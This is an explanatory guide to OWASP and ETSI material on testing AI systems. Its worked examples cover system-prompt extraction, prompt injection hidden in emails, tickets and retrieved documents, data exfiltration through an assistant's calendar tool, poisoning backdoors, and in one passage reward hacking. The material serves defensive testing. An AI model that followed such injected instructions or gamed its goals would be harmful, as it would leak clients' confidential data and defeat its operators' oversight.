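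The guide spreads related tests across its four layers. Poisoning appears in both the model and infrastructure layers, and tests for leaked data appear in three layers. A team that tests only the layer it manages could miss part of a problem.

### Choosing tests and running them

Few teams need all 32 tests, so the guide begins with threat modelling, in which a team works out what could go wrong in its own system before testing it. One chapter maps threats to the parts of an AI system, and another covers threats to responsible AI. Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*, a summary for security professionals, lists the NIST taxonomy and Google's Secure AI Framework among the frameworks the OWASP guide follows.

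Suppose a credit union builds an assistant on a rented language model. The assistant uses a policy document to answer questions about loans, and it reads applications and recommends whether an employee should approve them. The team would diagram the system, mark where text and data enter and leave, and ask at each point what an attacker could do and what could fail even without an attack. Applicants write part of the model's input, so the team would run the prompt injection tests. The recommendations affect who gets a loan, so it would also run the content bias test.

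The drawing also shows which tests the team cannot run. The credit union has no access to the supplier's training data, so it can't check it for poisoning or poor coverage. It can ask the supplier for evidence, and it should list those tests in the report as not done rather than omit them.

According to Hacker Noob Tips, every test follows the same pattern. The tester defines an objective, carries out the test, interprets the response and recommends a remedy. The guide does not prescribe particular tools. The fixed pattern helps different testers produce comparable reports, but most of the difficulty is in interpreting the response. The tests for prompt disclosure, hallucination and content bias show why.

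### Prompt disclosure

In this test, the tester tries to make the assistant reveal its system prompt. In mastepanoski's version, the tester asks the model to repeat, summarise or translate its instructions, asks indirectly what it was told to do, extracts the text in small pieces, and uses encodings that a filter might miss. The tester can also infer hidden instructions from the assistant's behaviour. For example, if the assistant refuses every application with an income below £18,000 and approves similar ones just above it, the tester can infer that the instructions set a minimum income.

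Someone then has to decide whether a response contains the real prompt. Escape's *Information Disclosure*, the documentation for a commercial scanning tool, describes an automatic method that sends a fixed catalogue of extraction prompts and confirms a leak if the response contains phrases typical of system prompts, such as "You are" or "Your role is". This is fast and repeatable, but it could wrongly report a leak if the credit union's assistant told an applicant "You are eligible for our standard loan". It could also miss a real leak if the assistant revealed its whole prompt in French and the tool searched only for English phrases.

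Trend Micro's *LLM as a Judge* describes using a second language model to detect leaked prompts, among other failures. This model can recognise a leaked prompt even if it has been translated or paraphrased. But an assistant may respond to an extraction attempt by making up plausible instructions, and a judge without access to the real prompt cannot distinguish these from a leak. The credit union's developers can, by comparing the response with the original prompt. They could also put a meaningless code word in the prompt and search every response for it, which would catch exact copying but not paraphrase.

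What should count as a failure in a test for system prompt leakage is less obvious. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises against treating the system prompt as a secret, so the result should depend on what the prompt contains as well as whether it leaks. An assistant that resists 50 extraction attempts but has a password in its prompt is in a worse position than one that reveals a harmless prompt at the first request.

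### Hallucination

A hallucination is invented or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. mastepanoski's version of the test uses questions about obscure facts that the tester can verify, requests for citations, and questions about people, companies or events that may not exist. The credit union could ask some questions that its policy covers, some that it doesn't, and some that rest on a false assumption, such as the interest rate on a loan it has never offered.

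Ministry of Testing, a community for software testers, distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source the model received, from extrinsic ones, which nobody can verify from that source. Whether either is a defect depends on the system's purpose, since invented content may be welcome in a story-writing tool. Suppose the credit union's policy has eight sections and allows members to repay a loan early without a fee after 12 months.

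| The assistant's answer | Relation to the policy | Is it a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Members can repay at any time without a fee | Contradicts it | Yes |
| Section 11 explains the fee | Cites a section that doesn't exist | Yes |
| Early repayment can improve a credit score | Goes beyond it, and may be true | Only if the assistant must keep to the policy |
| The policy doesn't mention early repayment | Contradicts it by denying that the rule exists | Yes |
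| The assistant declines to answer | Makes no claim about it | Not a hallucination, though it may be a fault |

Whether the third answer counts as a hallucination can change the result a great deal. If 6 answers out of 150 contradict the policy or cite something that doesn't exist, and another 15 add claims that the policy doesn't support, the hallucination rate is 4% on a strict definition and 14% on a broad one. Two teams could run the same test on the same assistant and report very different rates without either making a mistake. The last answer also matters, because an assistant that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The credit union should therefore report how many questions the assistant answered along with how many it got wrong.

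mastepanoski also includes calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the assistant gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct. If only 70 are, employees who rely on the stated confidence will check too few of its answers.

An employee with the policy open can judge whether an answer contradicts it. Simple code can check whether a cited section exists. Claims that go beyond the policy are harder to check and may need a lending specialist. Trend Micro argues that model judges are faster, cheaper and more consistent than people for checking large numbers of answers. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, since it can make the same mistake every time.

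A team can measure a model judge's accuracy by first having people label a sample. Suppose the people find 21 faulty answers among the 150, and the judge flags 20, including 14 that the people also marked as faulty.

| | People found a fault | People found no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the answer | 14 | 6 |
| Judge accepted the answer | 7 | 123 |

The judge agreed with the people on 137 answers, or 91%, but it missed a third of the faulty answers, and 30% of its flags were wrong. Overall agreement is a poor measure here because most answers are correct, so a judge that accepted every answer would still agree with the people 86% of the time.

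### Content bias, with a worked example

The content bias test checks whether a system treats people differently because of characteristics such as race, gender, age, religion or disability. In mastepanoski's version, the tester sends requests that differ only in signs of the person's identity and compares the results. Failures include different decisions, stereotyped language and less helpful answers for some groups. Ordinary code can count approvals and refusals, but judging whether one reply is colder than another requires human reviewers, preferably including some from the groups concerned, or a model whose judgments those reviewers have checked.

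Suppose the credit union submits 400 test applications, 200 with names common among men and 200 with names common among women. The two sets are similar in income, debts and credit history.

| | Men's names | Women's names |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 200 | 200 |
| Recommended for approval | 120 | 104 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 52% |

The difference is 8 percentage points and the ratio is 0.52 / 0.60, or about 0.87. But another 400 applications would give slightly different rates by chance. The standard error of the difference, which measures this chance variation, is

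SE = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the approval rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applications. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.52 × 0.48/200), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side, which gives a range from −1.7 to 17.7 points. The results are therefore compatible with no gap at all and with a very large one. The ratio is equally uncertain, with a range from about 0.73 to 1.03.

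If the same rates came from 2,000 applications in each group, the range would shrink to between 4.9 and 11.1 points. The credit union could then be fairly confident that the gap was real.

A better design can achieve something similar without more applications. The team could take 200 applications and submit each one twice, changing only the name. Suppose the assistant recommends approving 100 under both names and refusing 76 under both. It recommends approving another 20 only with the man's name and 4 only with the woman's name. The approval rates are still 60% and 52%, but each application now serves as its own comparison. The standard error becomes

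SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

where *b* and *c* are the 20 and 4 applications whose result changed, and *n* is 200. This gives about 2.4 points and a range from 3.3 to 12.7, which excludes zero. The assistant may also change its answer by chance, so the team should submit some identical applications twice to see how often that happens.

Changing only the name can miss unequal treatment, because a model can treat groups differently based on other details. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026), a study from a consultancy, describes concern in insurance about variables that stand in for protected characteristics such as gender. In a loan application, a career break could stand in for gender. If the assistant marks down anyone with a career break, and more women than men have taken one, women will get fewer loans. The paired test will not detect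 this because both copies of each application have the same work history. Comparing approval rates for real applicants would capture the effect, but the rates would also reflect differences in income and debt that the credit union may be entitled to consider.

### Where the pass mark comes from

A statistical estimate that a gap is probably between 4.9 and 11.1 points doesn't determine whether a gap of that size is acceptable. Under the 1978 US federal guidelines on hiring, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. The credit union's ratio of 0.87 would be above that threshold, but the assistant would fail if the credit union's own policy allowed a difference of at most 3 points.

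The choice of measure affects how fair a result looks. Suppose a different lender approves 98% of men and 96% of women. The ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.98, which looks close to equal, but the lender refuses women twice as often as men. A team that chose its measure after seeing these results could make them look almost perfect or very bad.

Choosing a measure also means choosing what fairness requires. If 60% of applicants in one group and 50% in another would repay a loan, a lender that approved exactly those applicants would approve 60% of the first group and 50% of the second. It would treat applicants who would repay the same way in both groups, but its approval rates would be unequal. Whether that is fair depends on why the groups differ and what the law allows, and a tester has no special authority to settle either question.

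The pass mark should therefore come from a law, a regulator or a policy that somebody responsible has approved before testing begins. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology agency, includes deciding whether an application meets a baseline as a separate step in version 1.0 of its starter kit for testing LLM applications. The agency consulted more than 60 companies on the kit and calls this version a first step towards codifying standards for AI testing. Separating the decision from the measurement also makes disagreements easier to resolve, because people can agree that a gap is 8 points and still argue about the limit.

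### Do the tests measure what they claim to?

*Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* identifies one way a precise test can measure the wrong thing. Auditors often test a model with a single arrangement of the prompt, usually one that includes all the relevant information, and assume the result holds for other arrangements. Language models are sensitive to context, so bias that is absent with one prompt may appear with another that the organisation uses in practice.

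The credit union could run into this problem if it tested only complete applications. The assistant might rely little on a name when an application includes full details of income and debts, but make an assumption when the income is missing. Suppose the gap between men and women is 1 point for complete applications and 9 points for incomplete ones, and 30% of real applications are incomplete. The overall gap is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9, or 3.4 points. The assistant would stay within a 3-point limit in a test with complete applications but exceed it in service.

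Published results from October, a digital health company, show how much the choice of test cases matters. An earlier version of its *Prompt Bias Testing* had the heading "No Bias Detected Across All Agents Tested". The company had sent identical prompts under different demographic profiles in 959 test cases, and its model judge flagged none. Even if those cases were a fair sample of real conversations, that result would be compatible with a true rate of about one case in 320.

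*Prompt Bias Testing* (September 2026), by the company October, gives more detail about a new evaluation. October collected 1,044 pairs of cases but excluded 221 because changing the demographic profile had not changed what the application sent to the model, so these pairs could not have revealed bias. Another 2 had no result from the judge. Six of the remaining 821 pairs reached the threshold for review, a score of 7 out of 10. October describes this as evidence about the sampled cases and "not a general finding of no bias".

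If October had counted the 221 unchanged pairs as passes, a fifth of its test could not have failed. Any team that runs a bias test should first compare the two inputs in each pair to confirm that they differ. October chose the threshold of 7, and a threshold of 5 might have flagged more pairs. The company also tested its own products, but it published the exclusions and the weaker conclusion, which makes the later result more believable than the earlier one.

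The guide's tests for over-reliance and explainability raise a different problem, because a tester can easily measure something related to these properties instead of the properties themselves. In mastepanoski's version of the over-reliance test, the tester looks for warnings, signs of uncertainty and a human review step. These interface features don't show whether people over-rely on the system, since an employee may ignore every warning. The credit union would learn more by including deliberately wrong recommendations in a training exercise and counting how many its employees accept.

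To test explainability, the tester needs to check whether an explanation is true as well as whether it makes sense. Suppose the assistant rejects an application and gives low income as the reason. The tester can resubmit the application with only the income changed. If the assistant still rejects it at a much higher income, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. This test works for simple reasons but becomes difficult when a decision depends on several factors at once.

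Goal alignment is probably the hardest property on the list to test. mastepanoski's version includes looking for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose, and for side effects of pursuing a goal. Somebody has to state the goal precisely before testing. The credit union wants to lend to people who can repay, help members in difficulty and answer quickly, and its managers may disagree about which matters most. Even with an agreed goal, important failures may appear only in unusual situations. If the assistant acts against its purpose in one conversation out of 1,000, a test with 200 typical conversations will miss this about 82% of the time. Passing a short test is therefore weak evidence that a system is aligned, although such a test can still find misalignment.

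### The case for a broad guide

OWASP argues for broad testing because AI systems now support important decisions in healthcare, finance and public services. These systems can fail through bias, false information, opaque output or gradual loss of accuracy, as well as through attack. Wrongly refusing someone a loan does much the same harm whether the cause is a hacker or a flaw in the training data.

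OWASP's evidence for this is weaker than its argument. It cites the NIST attack taxonomy and the LLM list as proof that AI systems fail for reasons far beyond security. But the taxonomy classifies attacks and the list covers security risks, so neither is an obvious source on explainability or how models degrade over time. OWASP also asserts that the industry is converging on trustworthiness as the objective, yet the OWASP AI Exchange focuses mainly on security and treats checking a model's performance as a separate activity.

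A better practical reason to plan the tests together is that fixing one failure can cause another. The credit union might reduce prompt injection by blocking applications with unusual spelling or grammar, but the filter could then reject more applications from people who write English as a second language. A security team that measured only successful attacks would report an improvement, while a bias test on the same version could detect the extra rejections.

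The main objection is that breadth may take time and attention from security. A team with 16 days for testing could spend half a day on each of the 32 tests, which is too little for a serious attempt at indirect prompt injection and probably too little for a useful study of bias. The work also requires different people, since a penetration tester who is excellent at extracting data from an application may have no training in lending law or statistics. If the organisation adds the new tests to that person's job, both kinds of testing are likely to suffer.

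Threat modelling reduces this problem if the team is willing to leave tests out. The credit union could focus on prompt injection, data leaks, hallucination and content bias, and give the last two to people who understand lending. It should also avoid combining the results into one score. An assistant that passes 31 of 32 tests has a pass rate of 97%, but the failed test might be the one for runtime exfiltration, which could mean an attacker is able to copy members' financial records.

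## The OWASP AI Exchange and how a security test is run

The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online reference on threats to AI systems, the controls against them and ways to test whether a system withstands attack. It covers language models, predictive models and older rule-based systems. Rob van der Veer, who also co-led the Machine Learning Security Top 10, founded it in 2022. According to OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview*, more than 170 selected experts now write it for people who work in security, privacy, engineering, testing and governance. Their expert consensus is self-claimed, but they have also supplied text to formal standards.

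The OWASP AI Exchange is a single text of over 300 pages that is revised continuously, whereas OWASP's GenAI Security Project publishes separate documents, such as the Top 10 for LLM Applications. In August 2025, the Exchange's testing chapter listed threats and reviewed tools but gave no test procedures. OWASP's *AI Exchange* (2026), a snapshot from 21 April 2026, included a procedure for prompt injection. By 28 August 2026, the Exchange also included procedures for evasion and RAG. A tester who follows any of these procedures should record the date of the copy.

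### Where attacks happen and which tests find them

Suppose a law firm has an LLM assistant that searches case files, reads incoming email and sends replies. The firm fine-tuned the model on its old letters. Each lawyer is allowed to see only their own clients' files. An attacker who wants a confidential settlement figure has several ways to get it.

The attacker could email the firm a document with hidden instructions that make the assistant reply with the figure. OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* covers attacks like this, in which someone misuses a deployed model by sending it input. The attacker could also bribe the contractor who prepares the old letters for fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in the model, which would be a development-time threat. Or the attacker could break into the server that stores the assistant's logs, without sending the model anything. OWASP AI Exchange's *4.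 Runtime conventional security threats* covers ordinary hacking like this when it affects something specific to AI, such as the documents a model retrieves.

No single test would find all these weaknesses. OWASP AI Exchange's *5. AI security testing* therefore divides the work into three strategies.

| Strategy | What the tester does | What it can find | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
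| Conventional penetration testing | Attacks the servers, logins, databases and interfaces around the model | Break-ins that expose or change stored prompts, documents or model files | Prompt injection, evasion and other attacks through ordinary use |
| Validation of model performance | Runs normal cases and compares the answers with the expected ones | Poisoning that changes everyday behaviour, and faults that involve no attacker | Backdoors and most evasion |
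| AI security testing | Imitates attacks on the model | Prompt injection, evasion, leaks in the model's answers and copying through queries | Flaws in ordinary software, and backdoors with an unknown trigger |

Performance validation, which teams already use to check accuracy, also works as a security test because tampering that affects ordinary inputs lowers the score. OWASP AI Exchange's *1. General controls* recommends validating a model after any retraining, before deployment and, where the remaining risk justifies it, periodically in service. The team should store the test cases apart from the training data, so that an attacker who changes one cannot easily change the other. A lower score does not prove an attack, because the world may have changed since training or somebody may have misconfigured the system. The team can go back to an earlier version while it investigates.

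### A prompt injection test in nine steps

The OWASP AI Exchange sets out its prompt injection test in nine steps. The law firm could apply them as follows.

1. The tester collects known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool and checks that they cover the main strategies, such as overriding instructions or disguising text with an encoding. The tester sets aside attacks whose success the firm would tolerate, in case it becomes less tolerant later.
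2. The tester tailors the attacks to the firm. A generic attack might try to get offensive language out of a chatbot, while a tailored one tries to get the settlement figure or send an email to an opponent.
3. The tester pairs each attack with a detector, which is an automatic check of whether it worked. One detector could search the answer for the settlement figure, and another could watch for unexpected use of the email tool.
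4. The tester puts some attacks into emails and PDFs, which must reach the model by the same route as real ones. The firm may have to build a special interface for this.
5. Software creates variations of each attack by substituting synonyms, changing the formatting or encoding the text. These show whether a filter can recognise an attack in a different form.
6. The tester runs everything several times with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as the live system.
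7. For each attack that worked, the tester judges how much harm it would do. A rude reply to a lawyer matters less than a leaked case file.
8. The firm decides whether it can accept that harm, given how likely somebody is to try the attack. If it cannot, the system fails.
9. The firm repeats the test regularly, and at least before each deployment, with an updated set of attacks.

The tester should send the attacks to the application rather than directly to the model, so that the test includes the application's filters. Testing the model alone might turn up attacks that a filter would have blocked, or miss weaknesses that the application's prompts create.

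Testing tools can automate much of this, but they differ in what they cover. The AI Exchange reviews five open-source tools for generative AI and marks only one, Promptfoo, as covering indirect prompt injection. The reviews date from 2024 and may not match current versions, so the firm should check whether its tool can deliver an attack inside a document.

### What counts as a success

The measured success rate depends on the detectors. In one of the OWASP AI Exchange's examples, the attack is a request for somebody's phone number, and the detector flags any series of digits. This detector would wrongly flag an answer containing a date and would miss a phone number written in words. It is good enough to select answers for a person to read, but not to calculate a rate. If an attack works in 10 of 200 runs and the detector flags only 7 of them, the tester will report 3.5% instead of 5%.

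Checking what the system did is usually more reliable than searching its answer. In another example, a support ticket contains an instruction, hidden as white text on a white background, for an assistant to fetch a database password. The detector checks whether the assistant used the password tool and then sent data outside the organisation, regardless of how the assistant worded its reply.

The tester also needs harmless inputs, because a filter that blocks everything would pass every attack test. If the firm receives 3,000 legitimate emails a week and a new filter blocks 1% of them, its lawyers would lose about 30 emails, one of which might contain a court deadline.

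At the decision stage, the AI Exchange tells testers to assume that attackers know the attacks. A direct attack is therefore likely whenever outsiders can type into the system. The likelihood of an indirect attack depends on whether somebody can get text into the system unnoticed, which is easy at a law firm that accepts email from anyone. A successful attack can still be acceptable if it triggers an alert and staff can respond in time. Holding a suspicious email until staff approve it would protect the settlement figure, but alerting them ten minutes after it was sent would not.

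The AI Exchange gives little weight to resistance to variations of an attack, because attackers can get the same variation tools as testers. This resistance mainly stops people who are playing around, so it matters much less when the worst outcome is a leaked case file than when it is an embarrassing screenshot.

Firms differ in how much harm they accept, so a "pass" alone means little to a client or insurer. A firm should also report how often each attack worked, what it achieved and why the firm accepted any remaining risk.

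### How many runs are enough

The AI Exchange recommends repeated runs without giving a number. The right number depends on how rare a success the firm wants to catch. If an attack works with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one success is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Solving for *n* gives

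*n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *p*)

If an attack works 2% of the time, a tester needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) is 148.3.

| True success rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A tester who sees no successes can use the same formula to work out how high the true rate might be. The upper 95% bound is the rate *p* at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. No successes in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and none in 300 runs with a rate of up to about 1%.

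A rate of 1% may still be too high, because the attacker can also repeat the attack. Someone who sent the firm 100 emails, each with an independent 1% chance of working, would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The AI Exchange warns against dismissing an outcome with severe consequences just because it seldom appears in testing.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. Suppose an attack succeeds in 3 of 100 runs, the developers change the filter, and the attack then succeeds in none of 100. If the change had no effect and the three successes fell at random among the 200 runs, all three would fall in the first 100 about 12% of the time. The developers would need more runs to be confident that the change had helped.

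Repeating every attack this many times becomes expensive across a whole test set. Running 200 attacks 149 times each takes 29,800 runs, and adding five variations of every attack raises the total to 178,800. At 2p a run, that costs £3,576, plus the time of anyone who has to read doubtful answers. The firm could reasonably run the attacks that threaten client files 300 times each and those that produce a rude reply only 20 times each.

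### Attackers who adapt

The formulas assume that every run is independent and has the same chance of success. That assumption describes an attacker poorly, but it is reasonable for a machine that sends identical text to an unchanged system in separate conversations.

Repeating an attack mostly provides information about that attack. Suppose the tester writes 20 attacks, runs each 50 times and sees no successes. Using 3/*n* with 1,000 runs suggests a success rate below 0.3%. But if each wording either nearly always works or nearly always fails, the tester has in effect only 20 results, and the upper bound on the share of similar wordings that would work is about 14%. To reduce this uncertainty, the tester would need more wordings rather than more repetitions. The 14% bound also assumes that the 20 wordings are a fair sample of what an attacker would try.

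An attacker also learns from failure. If the assistant refuses to discuss settlements but will summarise a file, the attacker can ask for a summary next. The invented figures below compare an attacker whose chance of success on each attempt stays at 1% with one whose chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at a constant 1% | Chance when each failure adds one point |
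|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 43% |
| 20 | 18% | 90% |

The OWASP AI Exchange warns that an agent's resistance to single messages does not predict its behavior over a long conversation, because a restriction that holds at first may fail by the tenth message. For attacks that unfold over several messages, the tester should count each whole conversation as one run.

Research on evasion shows that testing with a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. Vassilev and colleagues mention 13 defences that failed against attacks designed for them. Repeating the developers' own tests thousands of times would not have revealed those weaknesses.

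A better test gives a skilled person full details of the filter and a fixed amount of time to beat it. The law firm could allow five days and report that limit beside the result. "Nobody got through in five days" is less precise than a percentage, but more relevant to the threat from a determined attacker. The AI Exchange's prompt injection procedure includes crafting creative attacks for the specific system, but a hurried team could complete most of the steps with a downloaded list of attacks and automatic variations. Its result would reveal little about an attacker who adapts.

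### Testing retrieval in parts

The law firm's assistant uses RAG, so a tester who only reads its answers cannot tell why an attack failed. The search may not have found the planted document, the model may have ignored it, or the software that imports documents may have dropped the hidden text.

The difference matters because an attacker may be able to remove the obstacle. Suppose the search finds a planted document for 10% of relevant questions, and the model then follows the document's instructions half the time. The attack works 5% of the time. If the attacker rewrites the document so that the search finds it for 80% of those questions, the attack will work 40% of the time, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. A tester who measured the two rates separately would have noticed this risk.

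The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to import a test document through the real pipeline and confirm that the search can find it before checking whether the model acts on it. Testers should also put attacks in documents that are unlikely to rank first, because search systems sometimes return unexpected passages.

Permissions need a separate test. The search index built from a firm's files often doesn't enforce the access rules of the system where the files were originally stored. A junior lawyer's question could then bring passages from another client's file into the model's input. If the model declined to reveal them, a tester reading its answer would see nothing wrong. The AI Exchange still counts this as a failure, because confidential text has reached the model's input when it shouldn't have. A different question or a prompt injection might make the model reveal it.

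SC Media's *What AI validation actually tests* describes a system with this gap. Testers had confirmed that prompt injection would not make the model run malicious code or leak credentials, but nobody had tested whether the retrieval system stayed within its authorised scope when a query was designed to cross classification boundaries.

The tester checks permissions by querying the index directly with different users' credentials and comparing the results with the original access rules. This avoids most of the sampling problem, because permission checks in ordinary code should give the same result every time. A script could search for a passage from each case file using each lawyer's credentials. The AI Exchange recommends a similar approach for agents, in which the tester sends forbidden tool requests directly to the software that is supposed to block them.

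Other RAG tests look for problems that no question to the assistant would reliably expose:

- The tester deletes or restricts a document and checks that its passages also disappear from the index and any cache.
- The tester forges a document's author or date and checks whether the system trusts it more.
- The tester takes the stored embeddings, as a thief with a stolen backup could, and tries to reconstruct the original text.
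- The tester edits a document with the access an attacker would realistically have and measures whether the assistant's answers change.

The final report should also name any source of documents that the team did not test, such as a shared inbox.

### Evasion and data poisoning

Testing for evasion means searching for a harmful input. The first step in the OWASP AI Exchange is to determine which inputs an attacker could realistically produce. For example, an attacker who has to stand in front of a low-resolution camera cannot control individual pixels.

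The tester then searches for an input that is feasible and would cause unacceptable harm. If an attacker could obtain the model's parameters, the tester uses them to calculate which input changes are most likely to fool the model. Otherwise, the tester can send altered inputs and learn from the answers, or prepare the attack on a substitute model. Simple guesses based on knowledge of the subject can also work. The search stops when the tester finds a harmful input or has put in as much effort as a plausible attacker would.

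The AI Exchange illustrates this with a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester considers theft of the model very unlikely and so doesn't use its parameters. Sending altered photographs to the model produces only errors that are harmless or that an attacker could not create in practice. But a database of horse photographs with ages is available, and a plausible attacker is a machine learning expert who can spend several days on the attack. The tester therefore trains a substitute model on the database and finds photographs that fool it. Some also fool the real model, and one would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails the test.

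The August 2026 text gives no dedicated attack procedure for data poisoning, apart from the test of edited RAG documents. The main check is performance validation, which works better against sabotage than against backdoors. In an example from OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats*, an attacker labels pictures of houses as fighter planes to mislead a missile's camera system. A good test set would include houses and reveal the problem. If the attacker poisons only pictures of houses with white crosses on their doors, the crosses act as a trigger, like the yellow square on the stop signs, and the test will probably miss the backdoor.

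A developer who separates data preparation from the training environment can test the data as it moves between them. This may catch tampering by a supplier or contractor, but it would not protect against someone who already had access to the training environment.

### The GenAI Red Teaming Guide

In red teaming, people act as attackers and pursue a goal by whatever route they can find. The AI Exchange treats its security tests as one part of red teaming. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, which OWASP's GenAI Security Project released in January 2025, covers the wider activity.

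The Red Teaming Guide covers only generative AI, so a team with a fraud detector or an image classifier should use the AI Exchange instead. Besides model evaluation, the guide covers implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and analysis of how the system behaves while running. Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming* reports that the guide addresses toxicity, bias and misinformation as well as security, which brings it closer to the trustworthiness testing in the OWASP AI Testing Guide.

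It is also written for a broader readership, which includes risk managers, chief information security officers and business leaders as well as security professionals, engineers and red teams. A manager could use it to decide what a red team should examine, but the guidance for testers on how to pair an attack with a detector is in the AI Exchange.

The Red Teaming Guide is older than the agentic Top 10 and the 2026 LLM list, but Resilient Cyber reports that it already covered attacks that pass through several agents and ways to bypass permissions through interactions between agents. The OWASP AI Exchange now refers people testing agents to a newer guide it produced with the Cloud Security Alliance.

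Open-ended red teaming can find problems for which nobody has written a test. Suppose the law firm asks a red team to get a settlement figure to someone outside the firm. The team discovers that the assistant can create calendar invitations and puts a summary of the case in the title, which outside guests can read. An email with hidden instructions could therefore make the assistant invite the attacker to a meeting whose title contains the figure. The firm's fixed test set had detectors on the assistant's answers and its email tool, but none on the calendar.

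Red teams can also test the people around a system. The AI Exchange suggests checking whether false urgency or a long series of approval requests leads employees to approve something they would normally refuse. An automated test that counts an approval screen as a working control would miss this.

A red team's results depend heavily on its skill and time, so they are hard to compare from one year to the next. A fixed test set is better for checking whether last week's update made an old attack work again. The firm can use both by turning each red team discovery into a permanent test, in this case a detector that checks calendar titles for confidential details. It should still bring the red team back, because developers who keep adjusting their filters to pass a fixed set may only be getting better at blocking the attacks in it.

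## Requirements that can be audited and their legal force

An auditable requirement states who must act, sets a condition that an assessor can check, and makes clear what evidence would show it has been met. Advice usually lacks at least one of these. Standards bodies mark the difference with verbs. 3GPP, a partnership that writes standards for mobile networks, uses "shall" for requirements, which are mandatory criteria, and "should" for recommendations, which are advice.

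A requirement needs more than the word "shall" to be auditable. Two assessors applying "Suppliers shall take security seriously" to the same supplier could disagree, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

### From advice to a requirement

Suppose a housing association buys an assistant that answers tenants' questions and books repairs. The supplier built it on a rented language model and put the booking system's password in the system prompt, which is a case of hidden context exposure.

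The usual advice is "avoid putting secrets in the system prompt". A requirement on the same risk could read:

> The supplier shall not include any password, access token or cryptographic key in text that the application sends to the model, including system prompts, tool descriptions and retrieved documents. Before each release, the supplier shall run a test that uses every tool, search the complete model input for such credentials, and give the buyer the recorded input and the results.

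| Part | Advice | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Nobody in particular | The supplier |
| Condition | No "secrets", which the reader has to define | No password, token or key in any text sent to the model |
| Evidence | None | The recorded input and the search results, before each release |

An assessor can repeat the search and test it by planting a dummy password in a test copy of the prompt. If the search misses the dummy, a clean result on the real prompt is weak evidence that it contains no passwords.

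The requirement is narrower than the advice. The system prompt might also tell the assistant to approve repairs under £150 without a photograph, which a dishonest contractor could exploit. That rule is arguably a secret, but it isn't a password, token or key, so the application would pass. The buyer could add a requirement to cover it, but would then have to anticipate other cases too.

### The origins of EN 304 223

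ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), usually known as EN 304 223, is a European Standard for the security of AI systems that organisations intend to deploy. Most of its text comes from a British government document.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology consulted on a draft code between May and August 2024. The department reported that 80% of respondents endorsed its plan and that support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%, though the respondents were not a random sample of those who would have to follow the code. The UK government published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025. It is voluntary and builds on guidelines that the NCSC published in November 2023. The department also commissioned John Sotiropoulos, then a co-lead of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, to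 write an implementation guide. According to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the page that introduces both documents, the government planned from the start to submit them to ETSI as the basis for a global standard.

ETSI published the requirements in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, which divides 13 principles into 72 "trackable" ones (ETSI, 2025). It put the text through the European Standard approval process between September and December, adopted it on 8 December 2025 and published it as EN 304 223, version 2.1.1. ETSI kept the code's 13 principles and most of its wording, but extended the definition of a system operator to cover ongoing maintenance and added notes linking the standard's roles to those in the EU AI Act.

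The change of status matters more than these edits because national standards bodies have to publish or endorse a European Standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. ETSI set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for both. Companies can still choose whether to follow the standard. The UK government has promised to update its own code to match.

### Whom the provisions bind

ETSI assigns most duties to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System Operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it. Data Custodians control who may use the data and keep it intact. ETSI also defines End-users and "Affected entities". These are mostly people whom the other groups have to inform or support, although End-users share the duty to protect sensitive data.

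An organisation can have several roles. In the housing example, the company that made the model is a Developer, and so is the supplier, because it adapted the model. The housing association is a System Operator and probably also the Data Custodian for its tenancy records. If its own staff had built the assistant, it would be a Developer as well.

The 13 principles follow the life of a system. The table counts a provision as a requirement if it contains at least one "shall".

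| Phase | Principles | Requirements | Recommendations only | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 Awareness, 2 Secure design, 3 Threats and risks, 4 Human responsibility | 18 | 8 | Developers and System Operators give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems |
| Development | 5 Assets, 6 Infrastructure, 7 Supply chain, 8 Documentation, 9 Testing | 22 | 9 | Developers release hashes for model components they pass to others |
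| Deployment | 10 Communication with users | 4 | 1 | System Operators tell End-users how they will use and store their data |
| Maintenance | 11 Updates, 12 Monitoring | 3 | 5 | System Operators log system and user actions |
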